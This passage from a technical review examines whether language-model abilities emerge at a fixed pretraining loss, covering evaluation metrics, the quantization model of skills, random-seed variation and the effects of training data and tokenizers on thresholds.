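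The same baseline changes the interpretation of some of the 2023 evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that LaMDA's sudden gains on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores had been divided by the number of options, which would make the guessing baselines 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 for tasks with 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those baselines. Their suspicion is plausible because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe the two-option Brier score as a single squared error, which is what dividing by two gives.

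Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found emergence in other models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, even with a continuous score based on probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

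Du and colleagues gave no continuous scores for GSM8K or its Chinese translation, where the exact-match argument is strongest because a mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model got each step right 30% of the time, it would solve a four-step problem 0.8% of the time, or about 11 problems in 1,319. On a plot that runs up to 40%, this would look like zero. The threshold on GSM8K may be the point where the curve visibly rises above zero, which would fit the high correlation between its scores and loss.

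### Right and wrong answers become likelier together

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia and colleagues, followed the OPT models through training and seemed to support the metric explanation. On the 74 BIG-Bench tasks, the perplexity of the correct options fell as models grew, but so did the perplexity of the incorrect options. The larger models even assigned higher probability to strings of random tokens, probably because they were better at picking up patterns in the preceding text.

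Du and colleagues object to using the perplexity of correct options to measure ability on multiple-choice tests, because it can improve without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. For example, a model asked to name the largest planet might at first give "Jupiter" a probability of 1 in 50,000, like any other token. Later in training, it learns that the name of a planet should come next, and the probabilities of "Jupiter" and "Saturn" both rise to 10%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 10.8 nats to 2.3, but it still can't choose between the two. A measure of ability on these tests therefore has to compare the probabilities of right and wrong options.

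Xia and colleagues did make that comparison. They identified 12 tasks on which accuracy grew steadily and 6 "breakthrough" tasks on which it rose late. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8. In the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of 2.08 nats. Its similarity to 2.2 means little because the text and the tokenizer were different.

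Du and colleagues cite this widening gap as evidence for emergence, while Xia and colleagues concluded that the breakthrough tasks improve smoothly. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same curve. Accuracy climbs across many checkpoints without a jump, which is what Xia and colleagues meant by smooth, but the climb can still start late. Much of the disagreement comes from using "emergence" for both sudden jumps and late starts, and the loss-threshold claim requires only a late start.

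### Why a smooth loss gives an unpredictable score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps from a model's loss on an answer to its accuracy. All three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one. Using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, the team measured how closely a model's score on each question followed training compute.

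They started from the log probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then calculated the correct answer's share of the total probability of the listed options, and the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little difference, and converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

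The link weakens because the share also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If each of the three wrong options gets 0.2, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly, although its loss on the correct answer is the same. The Brier score is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so shifts among the wrong options affect a continuous metric too. This partly revises the 2023 advice. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score can remove an apparent jump, but it does not make performance on a question much more predictable.

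Forecasting accuracy also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which offers some hope of predicting them. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

They argue that these shifts don't cancel out when averaged over a whole test. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this is less of a problem for tests on which models already beat chance. The average score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, followed pretraining loss almost perfectly, regardless of how scores on individual questions shifted. The problem is more serious before the threshold, when the average doesn't yet show that the model prefers the right options.

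### A falling loss with accuracy stuck at chance

The clearest example of a measure that moves while accuracy does not comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained Mamba models, which use a different architecture from the Transformer, and measured their loss on the correct answers to several tests. On ARC-Challenge, the Mamba models never beat chance. Their loss on the correct answers nevertheless followed the same kind of formula as on the other tests:

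$$L_{\text{answer}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answer}}$$

Here *L*<sub>val</sub> is the loss on a validation set of ordinary text, and the two *E* terms are the irreducible losses on each kind of text. *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. The formula has no threshold. The loss on the answers falls as the validation loss falls, from early in training onwards.

This counts against any claim that nothing relevant changes while accuracy is at chance. It is weaker evidence against the threshold in accuracy, because the formula covers only the loss on the correct answers. If the loss on the wrong answers fell equally fast, as in the planet example, the models were no closer to choosing correctly. Since these models stayed at chance on ARC-Challenge, their results can't show whether accuracy would have risen gradually or after a bend.

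The format of the questions matters too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the wording of the answer, which a model can learn to predict better simply by becoming more fluent in scientific English. In the usual MMLU format, the answer is a letter. A model that has learned to reply with one of the four letters, but not which one is correct, gives each a probability of about 0.25, so its loss on the correct letter is about ln 4, or 1.39 nats. That loss can fall little further until the model does better than chance at picking the correct letter. So even the plain negative log probability of the correct answer could stay flat on MMLU while falling steadily on ARC-Challenge.

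Accuracy can change a great deal with the format of the test. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge when it judged each option separately, and 93% when it saw all the options together. The model's pretraining loss was the same in both cases, so a loss threshold found with one format may not hold for another.

### Which claims hold up?

The dispute combines three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that accuracy stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain level. Results from Du and colleagues' models support this well for MMLU and C-Eval, and MMLU has too many questions for a small test set to explain the flat accuracy. For GSM8K, the claim holds only within the precision of the test, which could miss a small early improvement.

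A stronger claim is that the curve of some continuous metric bends at the same point. The evidence also supports this, at least for MMLU, C-Eval and CommonsenseQA, and for the gap between right and wrong options on six BIG-Bench tasks. The next section discusses experiments that repeat training with many seeds and also find two separate groups of results under continuous metrics.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives further evidence that abrupt changes can be real. On tests built to show how models generalise, performance switched back and forth abruptly during training, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. But performance was stable on ten common datasets, including math word problems and knowledge questions. The abrupt switches also differ from a single threshold in loss.

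The strongest claim is that no metric shows progress before the threshold. Du and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate" the tipping point, but they tried only two, and the failure of some metrics can't prove that no better one exists. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) provides evidence against the claim. It describes DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different bodies of text at 14 scales. Continuous scores based on the likelihood of answers made results on MMLU, ARC and other tests more than 80% predictable from models with 0.01% of the target compute. These predictions concern which training text will give the better model, not when a model will start to score above chance. Still, they could not work if the small models' likelihoods contained no information about later performance.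 On tests where a model writes out its answer, repeated sampling can also reveal success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. The PassUntil method, covered in a later section, builds on this idea.

The threshold is therefore best described as the loss at which a model starts to measurably favour right answers over wrong ones. Some aspect of the model's answers usually improves before that, and whether this counts as progress in the ability depends on what improved. Learning to name a planet is progress towards naming the largest one, but merely ceasing to favour the letter A is not progress towards choosing the right answer.

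### When the harsh score is the one that matters

A smoother measure can help people forecast an ability without showing whether a model is useful yet. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy. When the question is whether a model can complete a harmful task, the relevant measure may be all-or-nothing, and a smooth one is sometimes hard to find.

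How much the threshold matters to users also depends on how easily they can check answers. With the 10-token answers from the start of this section, a model that gets half of its tokens right produces a fully correct answer once in 1,024 attempts on average. That is useless to someone who checks each answer by hand, but a programmer with an automatic test could run the attempts overnight. At a per-token accuracy of 0.8, the programmer would need about nine attempts, and at 0.95 fewer than two.

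## Why would an ability wait for a particular loss?

Language models seem to learn skills in roughly the same order, and the loss shows how far through that order a model has got. The falling loss itself probably does not cause abilities to appear. Chance also affects when a model learns a particular skill, so two models with the same loss near a threshold can differ in whether they have the ability.

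### How little one skill changes the average

Suppose that a skill, such as carrying a digit in addition, helps a model to predict one token in every 10,000. On that token it lowers the loss by 3 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token rises about 20-fold. Learning the skill lowers the average loss by

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 3 = 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

According to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model at a loss of 2.2 would improve as much from half a percent more training compute as from learning the skill. A model can therefore learn the skill completely without a visible change in its loss curve. It would have to learn more than 300 skills of this size to lower its loss by 0.1 nats, and the average loss does not show which ones it has learned. So the loss can predict a particular ability only if different models learn their skills in a similar order.

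Hundreds of small drops in loss at different times add up to a smooth curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of a validation set through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell within a short part of the run and then levelled off. The sum of the fitted drops closely matched the smooth validation curve.

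They also changed the mix of training data by giving small models equal numbers of arithmetic expressions at each of ten difficulty levels. The average loss then fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, though the models still learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. This supports the idea that the shape of an ordinary loss curve depends on how much there is to learn at each stage.

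Some abrupt changes don't show up even in the loss on single examples. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses fell at the same times. This separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying. They found carrying only when they split each change in loss among the directions in which the model's parameters had moved. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the older language model BERT, had already suggested that a smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes.

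Learning may not always be a single event, however. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models to measure how sensitive the loss was to the parts of a model that represent each of 12 concepts. For some concepts, the sensitivity stayed high or peaked repeatedly, which suggests that a model may learn a concept in several stages or need to keep reinforcing it.

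### A queue of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of many small drops into a theory. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a skill or not. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th skill in the queue helps with a share of tokens equal to

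$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where *α* sets how quickly usefulness declines and *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Each skill lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. After a model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is *a* plus the extra loss, *b* − *a*, on all the tokens whose skills it still lacks. Approximating that sum by an integral gives

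$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law, like the scaling laws that researchers measure.

The model implies a loss threshold for every skill. Each new skill lowers the loss a little, so the loss determines how many skills a language model has learned, and the fixed order determines which ones. A language model has skill *k* exactly when its loss is no higher than *L*<sub>k</sub>, whatever its size and however much text it was trained on. Du and colleagues' definition of emergence requires this. Skill *k* itself accounts for only a tiny part of the fall in loss to *L*<sub>k</sub>, and nearly all of the rest comes from unrelated skills.

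Rarer skills have lower thresholds. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps. When the number of steps grows tenfold, the part of the loss above the floor falls to 10<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup> of its earlier value. This is 55% if *α* is 0.35, which is close to the model-size exponent in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. A skill ten times rarer than one with a threshold of 2.2 nats, or 0.38 above the floor, would then have a threshold of about 2.03 nats. The result depends heavily on *α*, and Michaud and colleagues measured only 0.083 for the Pythia models.

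A model can't do a task that needs several skills until it has learned the last of them. Accuracy jumps if the task depends on one skill or on several learned at about the same point in training, and rises gradually if the skills are learned at different points. MMLU seems to fit the gradual case below a loss of 2.2, since different questions need different facts. Accuracy may be flat before then because nearly all the questions share a skill that models learn late, or because even the most common facts in the test are too rare for a model to learn earlier.

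The clearest support for the theory comes from an artificial dataset of 500 small problems. Each problem asks whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and some problems appear far more often than others. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped. Networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. Varying network size gave noisier results than varying the amount of data, possibly because the random starting parameters influenced which problems a network learned.

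The evidence from real text is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most tokens draw on several skills, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues found single drops, but this does not resolve the question, because they fitted a curve designed to pick out the main drop for each token.

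In another test, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. Many groups looked like recognizable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty in the measured slope is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but could not easily have refuted it.

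### How fixed is the order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* showed that models trained on different text learn simple tasks in a similar order. Of the 91 tasks, the models learned copying first, then changing the case of letters and altering word forms, then translation, and then many harder tasks.

The order in which skills appear also seems to depend on which skills build on others. Some of the 91 tasks combine two others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, and in only three did it appear before both. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several theories in which one skill makes the next one learnable, including one in which skills are learned in sequence, like falling dominoes. If such theories are right, a skill's frequency in the training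 text gives only a rough idea of its threshold.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found from token losses that models learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens that depend on nearby words before tokens that depend on words far back in the text. The models learned general web text and books early, mathematics in the middle, and explicit reasoning and computer code late.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Each of these skills would then improve over a range of losses instead of appearing at a single threshold. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the possibility that some tasks are impossible for a given architecture, no matter how often they occur in the training text. A model with that architecture would not gain the ability to do those tasks at any loss.

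The order in which models gain skills also differs somewhat from model to model, so skills that appear close together in one may appear in the opposite order in another. To find out how much the order varies by chance, researchers have to train the same model many times and change only the random seed.

### One ability, many arrival times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with existing Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. They tested four elementary abilities:

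- copying a string that appeared earlier in the input
- completing a word fragment the way the input had completed it before
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something

They counted an ability as present when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, and looked for the first saved checkpoint that did so.

The same ability appeared at different training steps depending on the random seed. Some of the smallest models never learned the copying task, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump.

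Baherwani and colleagues recorded when abilities appeared by training step, not by loss. But runs of the same size that differ only in seed normally have nearly the same loss at the same step, so an ability that appears at different steps in these runs must appear at different losses. The results are still consistent with a loss threshold that holds on average, because larger models both reach a given loss and acquire the abilities in fewer steps.

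They next looked for what had changed inside the models. A Transformer contains many *attention heads*, components that control how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Before the copying ability appeared, two of these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. When it appeared, one had begun to attend to the previous token and the other to the matching place in the original string.

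To test whether these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint with an ability and the one just before it. They ran the same input through both and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of what the model needed must already have been in place.

The transplant brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, which at this stage of training usually means 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The transplant shows which part was missing last, but not that the ability was nearly ready long before. The abilities are also very simple, and each test used a single input. The ability appeared at different times for different inputs to the same task, so an average over many inputs would have risen more gradually.

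Experiments on artificial data suggest that an ability can appear late because the model must first learn which inputs matter. Baherwani and colleagues trained small Transformers to compute each of 16 output bits from three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned which inputs one of the outputs depended on. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right inputs from the start, these plateaus disappeared. In a second task, where the relevant inputs lay in a much longer sequence, models made no progress in 10,000 steps without this help and learned almost immediately with it. Finding the relevant inputs took most of the training, and computing the answer was easy once the model attended to them.

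The 16 outputs were equally frequent, and different seeds learned them in different orders. This can be reconciled with the other evidence if large differences in frequency or difficulty fix the broad order of skills, while the order among skills that are about equally easy to learn depends on chance. That may be why copying comes before multi-step arithmetic in nearly every model. Baherwani and colleagues also propose that training searches for useful patterns separately in each attention head, so a model with more heads would tend to find a given pattern sooner.

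### Two clusters at the same loss

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the hundreds of small models mentioned earlier, whose results split into two groups. They trained the models on short counting or addition problems and tested them on longer ones. In the addition task, training covered numbers of up to 35 digits and the test used 40-digit numbers.

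At many sizes, one cluster of models could handle the longer problems and the other largely could not. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. Some models smaller than the size at which the jump occurred had already succeeded, but anyone who trained one model per size would probably see the jump and conclude that the task needed a model of that size. Models first succeeded at addition at a sharp minimum size, three layers in one set of models and a width of two attention heads in another, well before success became the usual outcome.

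Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. They rescored the addition models by the largest loss on any single token of each answer, a continuous measure, and still found two clusters.

Training many full-sized language models from scratch would have cost too much, so for MMLU they imitated independent runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each proportion of practice questions. With 5% practice questions, most models scored close to 0%. With 10%, some stayed near 0% and the others scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above the guessing level. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters,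 consistently reached that level with only 10%.

The clusters at 10% also appeared in a continuous score, the loss on the answers, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a single cluster would look so divided. But the ordinary language-modelling loss of 80 seeds formed one smooth cluster, so the measure that is supposed to predict these models' abilities barely distinguished them.

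This imitation is limited because every copy kept most of the parameters that Alibaba had trained, so the runs shared nearly all their training history. Models trained from scratch with different starting parameters might vary more than these copies did, or less if the damage to the final layers made the copies' learning unusually erratic. The mixtures also contained far more exam questions than ordinary pretraining text does.

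The two clusters also don't correspond to the two sides of Du and colleagues' threshold. A score near 0%, well below chance, means that the model failed to answer in the required format. The experiment therefore mainly shows that luck affects whether a model learns the format, which Du and colleagues' models had already learned before the bend. It doesn't show whether luck affects the later rise above chance as strongly.

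A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives the clearest example of models that perform equally well in training but differ in ability. The researchers trained models from scratch to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules give the right answer for all the training sentences and others like them. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the correct rule works on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With one mixture of training data, most six-layer models scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0%.

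### From a threshold to a range

If these results carry over to large models, the sharp break at the threshold in Du and colleagues' formula is too simple. As loss falls, the probability that a run has the ability would instead rise gradually, from near zero well above the threshold to near one well below it. A natural definition of the threshold would then be the loss at which half of all runs have the ability, and a useful estimate would also give the width of the range over which the probability rises.

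With only one run per size, the apparent starting point can easily be wrong. Suppose that 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three successive sizes. The ability would then first appear at the smallest size 20% of the time, at the middle size 40% and at the largest 32%, and it would not appear at all in the remaining 8%. Any of these outcomes could look like a clear result on a plot.

Du and colleagues' three long runs rose above chance at about the same loss, which is evidence that luck did not move the threshold very far in their tests. But three runs are too few to measure how much the threshold varies between runs. If the three thresholds had a sample standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.01 to 0.13, assuming a normal distribution. If it were 0.13, two runs could easily differ by more than 0.1 nats, which at a loss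 near 2.2 is more than a fivefold difference in compute.

The token losses reported by Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest a narrow range. In three runs that differed only in seed, the loss on the same tokens had its main drop at similar times. However, they illustrated this with only a few representative tokens, and differences of a few thousand steps can be hard to see in a plot of a long run. Most tokens in ordinary text may also depend on more common patterns than the ones a model must learn before it gains an ability.

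### Do broad tests average out the luck?

Luck should affect the score on a test with thousands of questions less than it affects any single skill, provided that the questions depend on many unrelated skills. If 500 such skills each had a 50% chance of being learned, the share that a model learned would vary between runs by only about 2 percentage points. But if every question also required one shared skill, such as answering in the right format, that skill would raise or lower the whole score, and adding more questions would not reduce its effect.

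van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that luck does largely cancel out on several multiple-choice tests. These are the same Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Final accuracy was similar for all ten seeds at each size, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters, both of which had sudden spikes in their loss during training. The models disagreed much more on individual questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers, pairs of seeds scored only about 0.5. Models with similar totals were therefore getting partly different questions right.

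This evidence comes from tests on which the models were already above chance. On harder tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, all the models scored near chance, so their agreement there is uninformative. The study could not show how scores on a broad test behave at the loss where they start to rise above chance, which is where a shared skill would matter most.

The most relevant models are the ten that *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained from different seeds, each with 7 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens. It measured how much scores differ between otherwise identical runs, so that developers can tell a real improvement from luck. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that large variation on unfamiliar problems persists at larger scales. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, these models would end at a loss of about 2.15, close to where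 scores in Du and colleagues' models began to rise. They would therefore be good models for checking whether MMLU scores form two clusters, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate checkpoints are not public. The standard deviation of the scores can't show whether there are two clusters, because two tight clusters can have the same standard deviation as one wide one.

Larger models succeeded more reliably in both of the 2026 studies that compared seeds, but luck may still matter at large scale. It became unimportant for copying at 160 million parameters because copying is easy for a model of that size. A harder ability probably has its own range of sizes and losses in which some runs succeed and others fail, and developers who train one large model at a time would see the result of only one run.

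## Does equal loss mean equal ability in differently trained models?

Equal loss means roughly equal ability only if the models are alike in other ways. Models of different sizes usually get about the same scores at the same loss if they share an architecture and a mixture of training text. A different mixture can move a loss threshold, and an architecture that changes how much computation a model does per token probably can too.

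### Changing one thing at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the broadest test, with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained small models, then changed one part of the training recipe and trained again from scratch. For each version, they plotted the loss on correct test answers against the loss on ordinary text. If the new checkpoints fell on the original curve, the change had not affected the relationship between the two losses.

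The curve did not visibly move when the team changed the number or width of the layers, the length of text that a model can take in at once, the learning rate (tenfold) or the schedule for lowering it. Changing the tokenizer or replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba moved the curve slightly. Changing the training text moved it a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile had a small effect.

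The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational content, and C4 is a more general collection of web text. The figures are in nats per token, and the last column also includes ARC-Challenge and PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

| Model | Training text | Mean loss, five validation sets | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | Mean loss, five tests |
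|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same mean validation loss, but their mean test losses differ by 0.74 nats. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, where the figures are unstable. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24, although its validation loss was only 0.09 higher. A change that large may reflect how well a model has learned the form of the answers rather than the subject matter. Without MMLU, the gap between the two Llama models shrinks to about 0.16 nats, and the C4 model does better on HellaSwag. So neither mixture is better for everything, and each seems to help models learn some things earlier.

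The result for architecture is also less consistent on single tests than on average. When both models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 nats lower than Llama's, a gap nearly as large as the 0.52 nats between the two Llama models trained on different text. When both were trained on C4, Llama's loss was slightly lower. Because a loss threshold applies to a single test, these exceptions matter more for thresholds than the averages suggest.

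The study doesn't locate any thresholds. It measured the loss on correct answers, which can fall while accuracy stays at chance, and the team's own models were small. None of its nine tests requires a model to write out a multi-step solution, which is the kind of task where architecture matters most.

### One test, two training mixtures

The most direct evidence that training text changes a loss threshold comes from OpenLLaMA, a public reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Its developers trained the first version on RedPajama, a public recreation of LLaMA's training data. For the second version, they mixed RedPajama with another set of web pages and a large collection of code. They trained each version on about a trillion tokens.

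Snell and colleagues located the thresholds by fitting a line with one bend, flat at losses above the threshold and rising below it:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the threshold, *B* is the score before the threshold and *A* is the slope after it. In the first version, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models both crossed the MMLU threshold at about the same loss during training. This independently supports Du and colleagues' finding that model size doesn't change the threshold, though the evidence again comes from very few training runs.

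However, the two tests did not share a threshold in these models, which were trained on a different mixture of text. Measured by the models' own training loss, MMLU scores started to rise at 1.81 nats and GSM8K scores at 1.98. In Du and colleagues' models, both started to rise at about 2.2, a coincidence that surprised the researchers.

Snell and colleagues compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA by measuring the loss of each on held-out text from C4. MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 2.226 in the first version and 2.318 in the second. By Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling formula, a model needs about three times as much compute to reach 2.226 as to reach 2.318. A forecaster who applied the second version's threshold to the first would therefore expect the ability much too early.

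Snell and colleagues take the result to mean that the second version's training data is better. But part of that version's training was on extra code, which helps little with predicting C4's web pages, so another possible explanation is that its loss on C4 understates how much it had learned.

The tokenizer is a more serious problem. Snell and colleagues write in the main text that the versions differ only in their training data, but say in the appendix that the second version has its own tokenizer. The thresholds differ by only 4%. If the second tokenizer split C4 into 4% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about that much even though the model predicted the text equally well. The comparison therefore fits the claim that data changes thresholds, but can't establish it without a correction for the tokenizer.

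### Which text should the loss come from?

Comparing the losses of models trained on different text requires a common validation set, but the choice of set favours some models over others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text and 3.66 on C4. Their Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.31 on FineWeb-Edu and 3.17 on C4. Each model had the lower loss on the kind of text it was trained on, so which one ranks better depends on the validation set.

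The text used to measure loss can change how models compare. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, measuring their loss on C4 and on text in 100 programming languages. When loss was measured on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on the programming text, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss.

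On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the better training set depended on which text was used to measure loss. Models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4, but lower than those with the same loss on programming text. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 very little, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger in other respects to predict code equally well.

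The same reversal could happen to thresholds. Models trained on one mixture might appear to gain an ability at a higher loss than models trained on another when loss is measured on web text, but at a lower loss when it is measured on code. This problem is much milder among models trained on a single mixture. Their losses on different texts fall together, so changing the validation set mostly just changes the loss value at which the threshold appears. For example, the MMLU threshold for the first version of OpenLLaMA is 1.81 on its training text and 2.23 on C4, but both figures describe the same point in training.

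### How many tests follow loss smoothly?

The models that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. That team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three bodies of web-based text. They described the average error over a set of tests with the formula

$$\text{error} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

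where *L* is the loss on C4 and *ε*, *k* and *γ* are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the subtracted term grows and the error shrinks. The curve is smooth and has no threshold.

Gadre and colleagues warned that single tests are harder to predict than the average. Lourie and colleagues then sorted all 46 tests in the collection by how scores change as loss falls:

- predictable: scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss
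- breakthrough: scores follow an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise after a flatter stretch
- inverse: scores get worse
- nonmonotonic: scores change direction
- noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss

Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) were predictable. The breakthrough tests come closest to showing a loss threshold, but some trendless tests may have thresholds too, because a test also looks trendless when every model is still guessing. Many of these models were probably too weak for the harder tests. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula puts the final loss of the largest model at about 2.18, roughly the loss at which Du and colleagues' models began to beat chance on MMLU.

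The 39% figure counts the tests that follow one particular shape of curve, not how often models with equal loss have equal scores. A test whose curve had a bend would not count as predictable, even if models of every size lay exactly on that curve. The figure is a good reason not to extrapolate a straight line, but weaker evidence against using loss to compare models.

Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tests used by both Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide project. Scores on three of the tests followed different patterns in the two projects, even though both measured loss on C4. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved cleanly in DataDecide's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only Gadre and colleagues' models showed a trend. On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves had different shapes and very different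 amounts of noise.

Some of this has mundane causes. Gadre and colleagues' testing software gave fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA, which changes the chance level. The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend on BoolQ. Lourie and colleagues left out another test, SIQA, because one release of the software marked wrong answers as correct. A published threshold is therefore hard to reuse without the exact questions, options and prompt format used to measure it.

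### Small models with very long training

*Overtraining* means training a small model on far more text than is optimal for its compute budget. If overtraining changed what a model can do at a given loss, thresholds from ordinary runs would not apply to many of the models people use.

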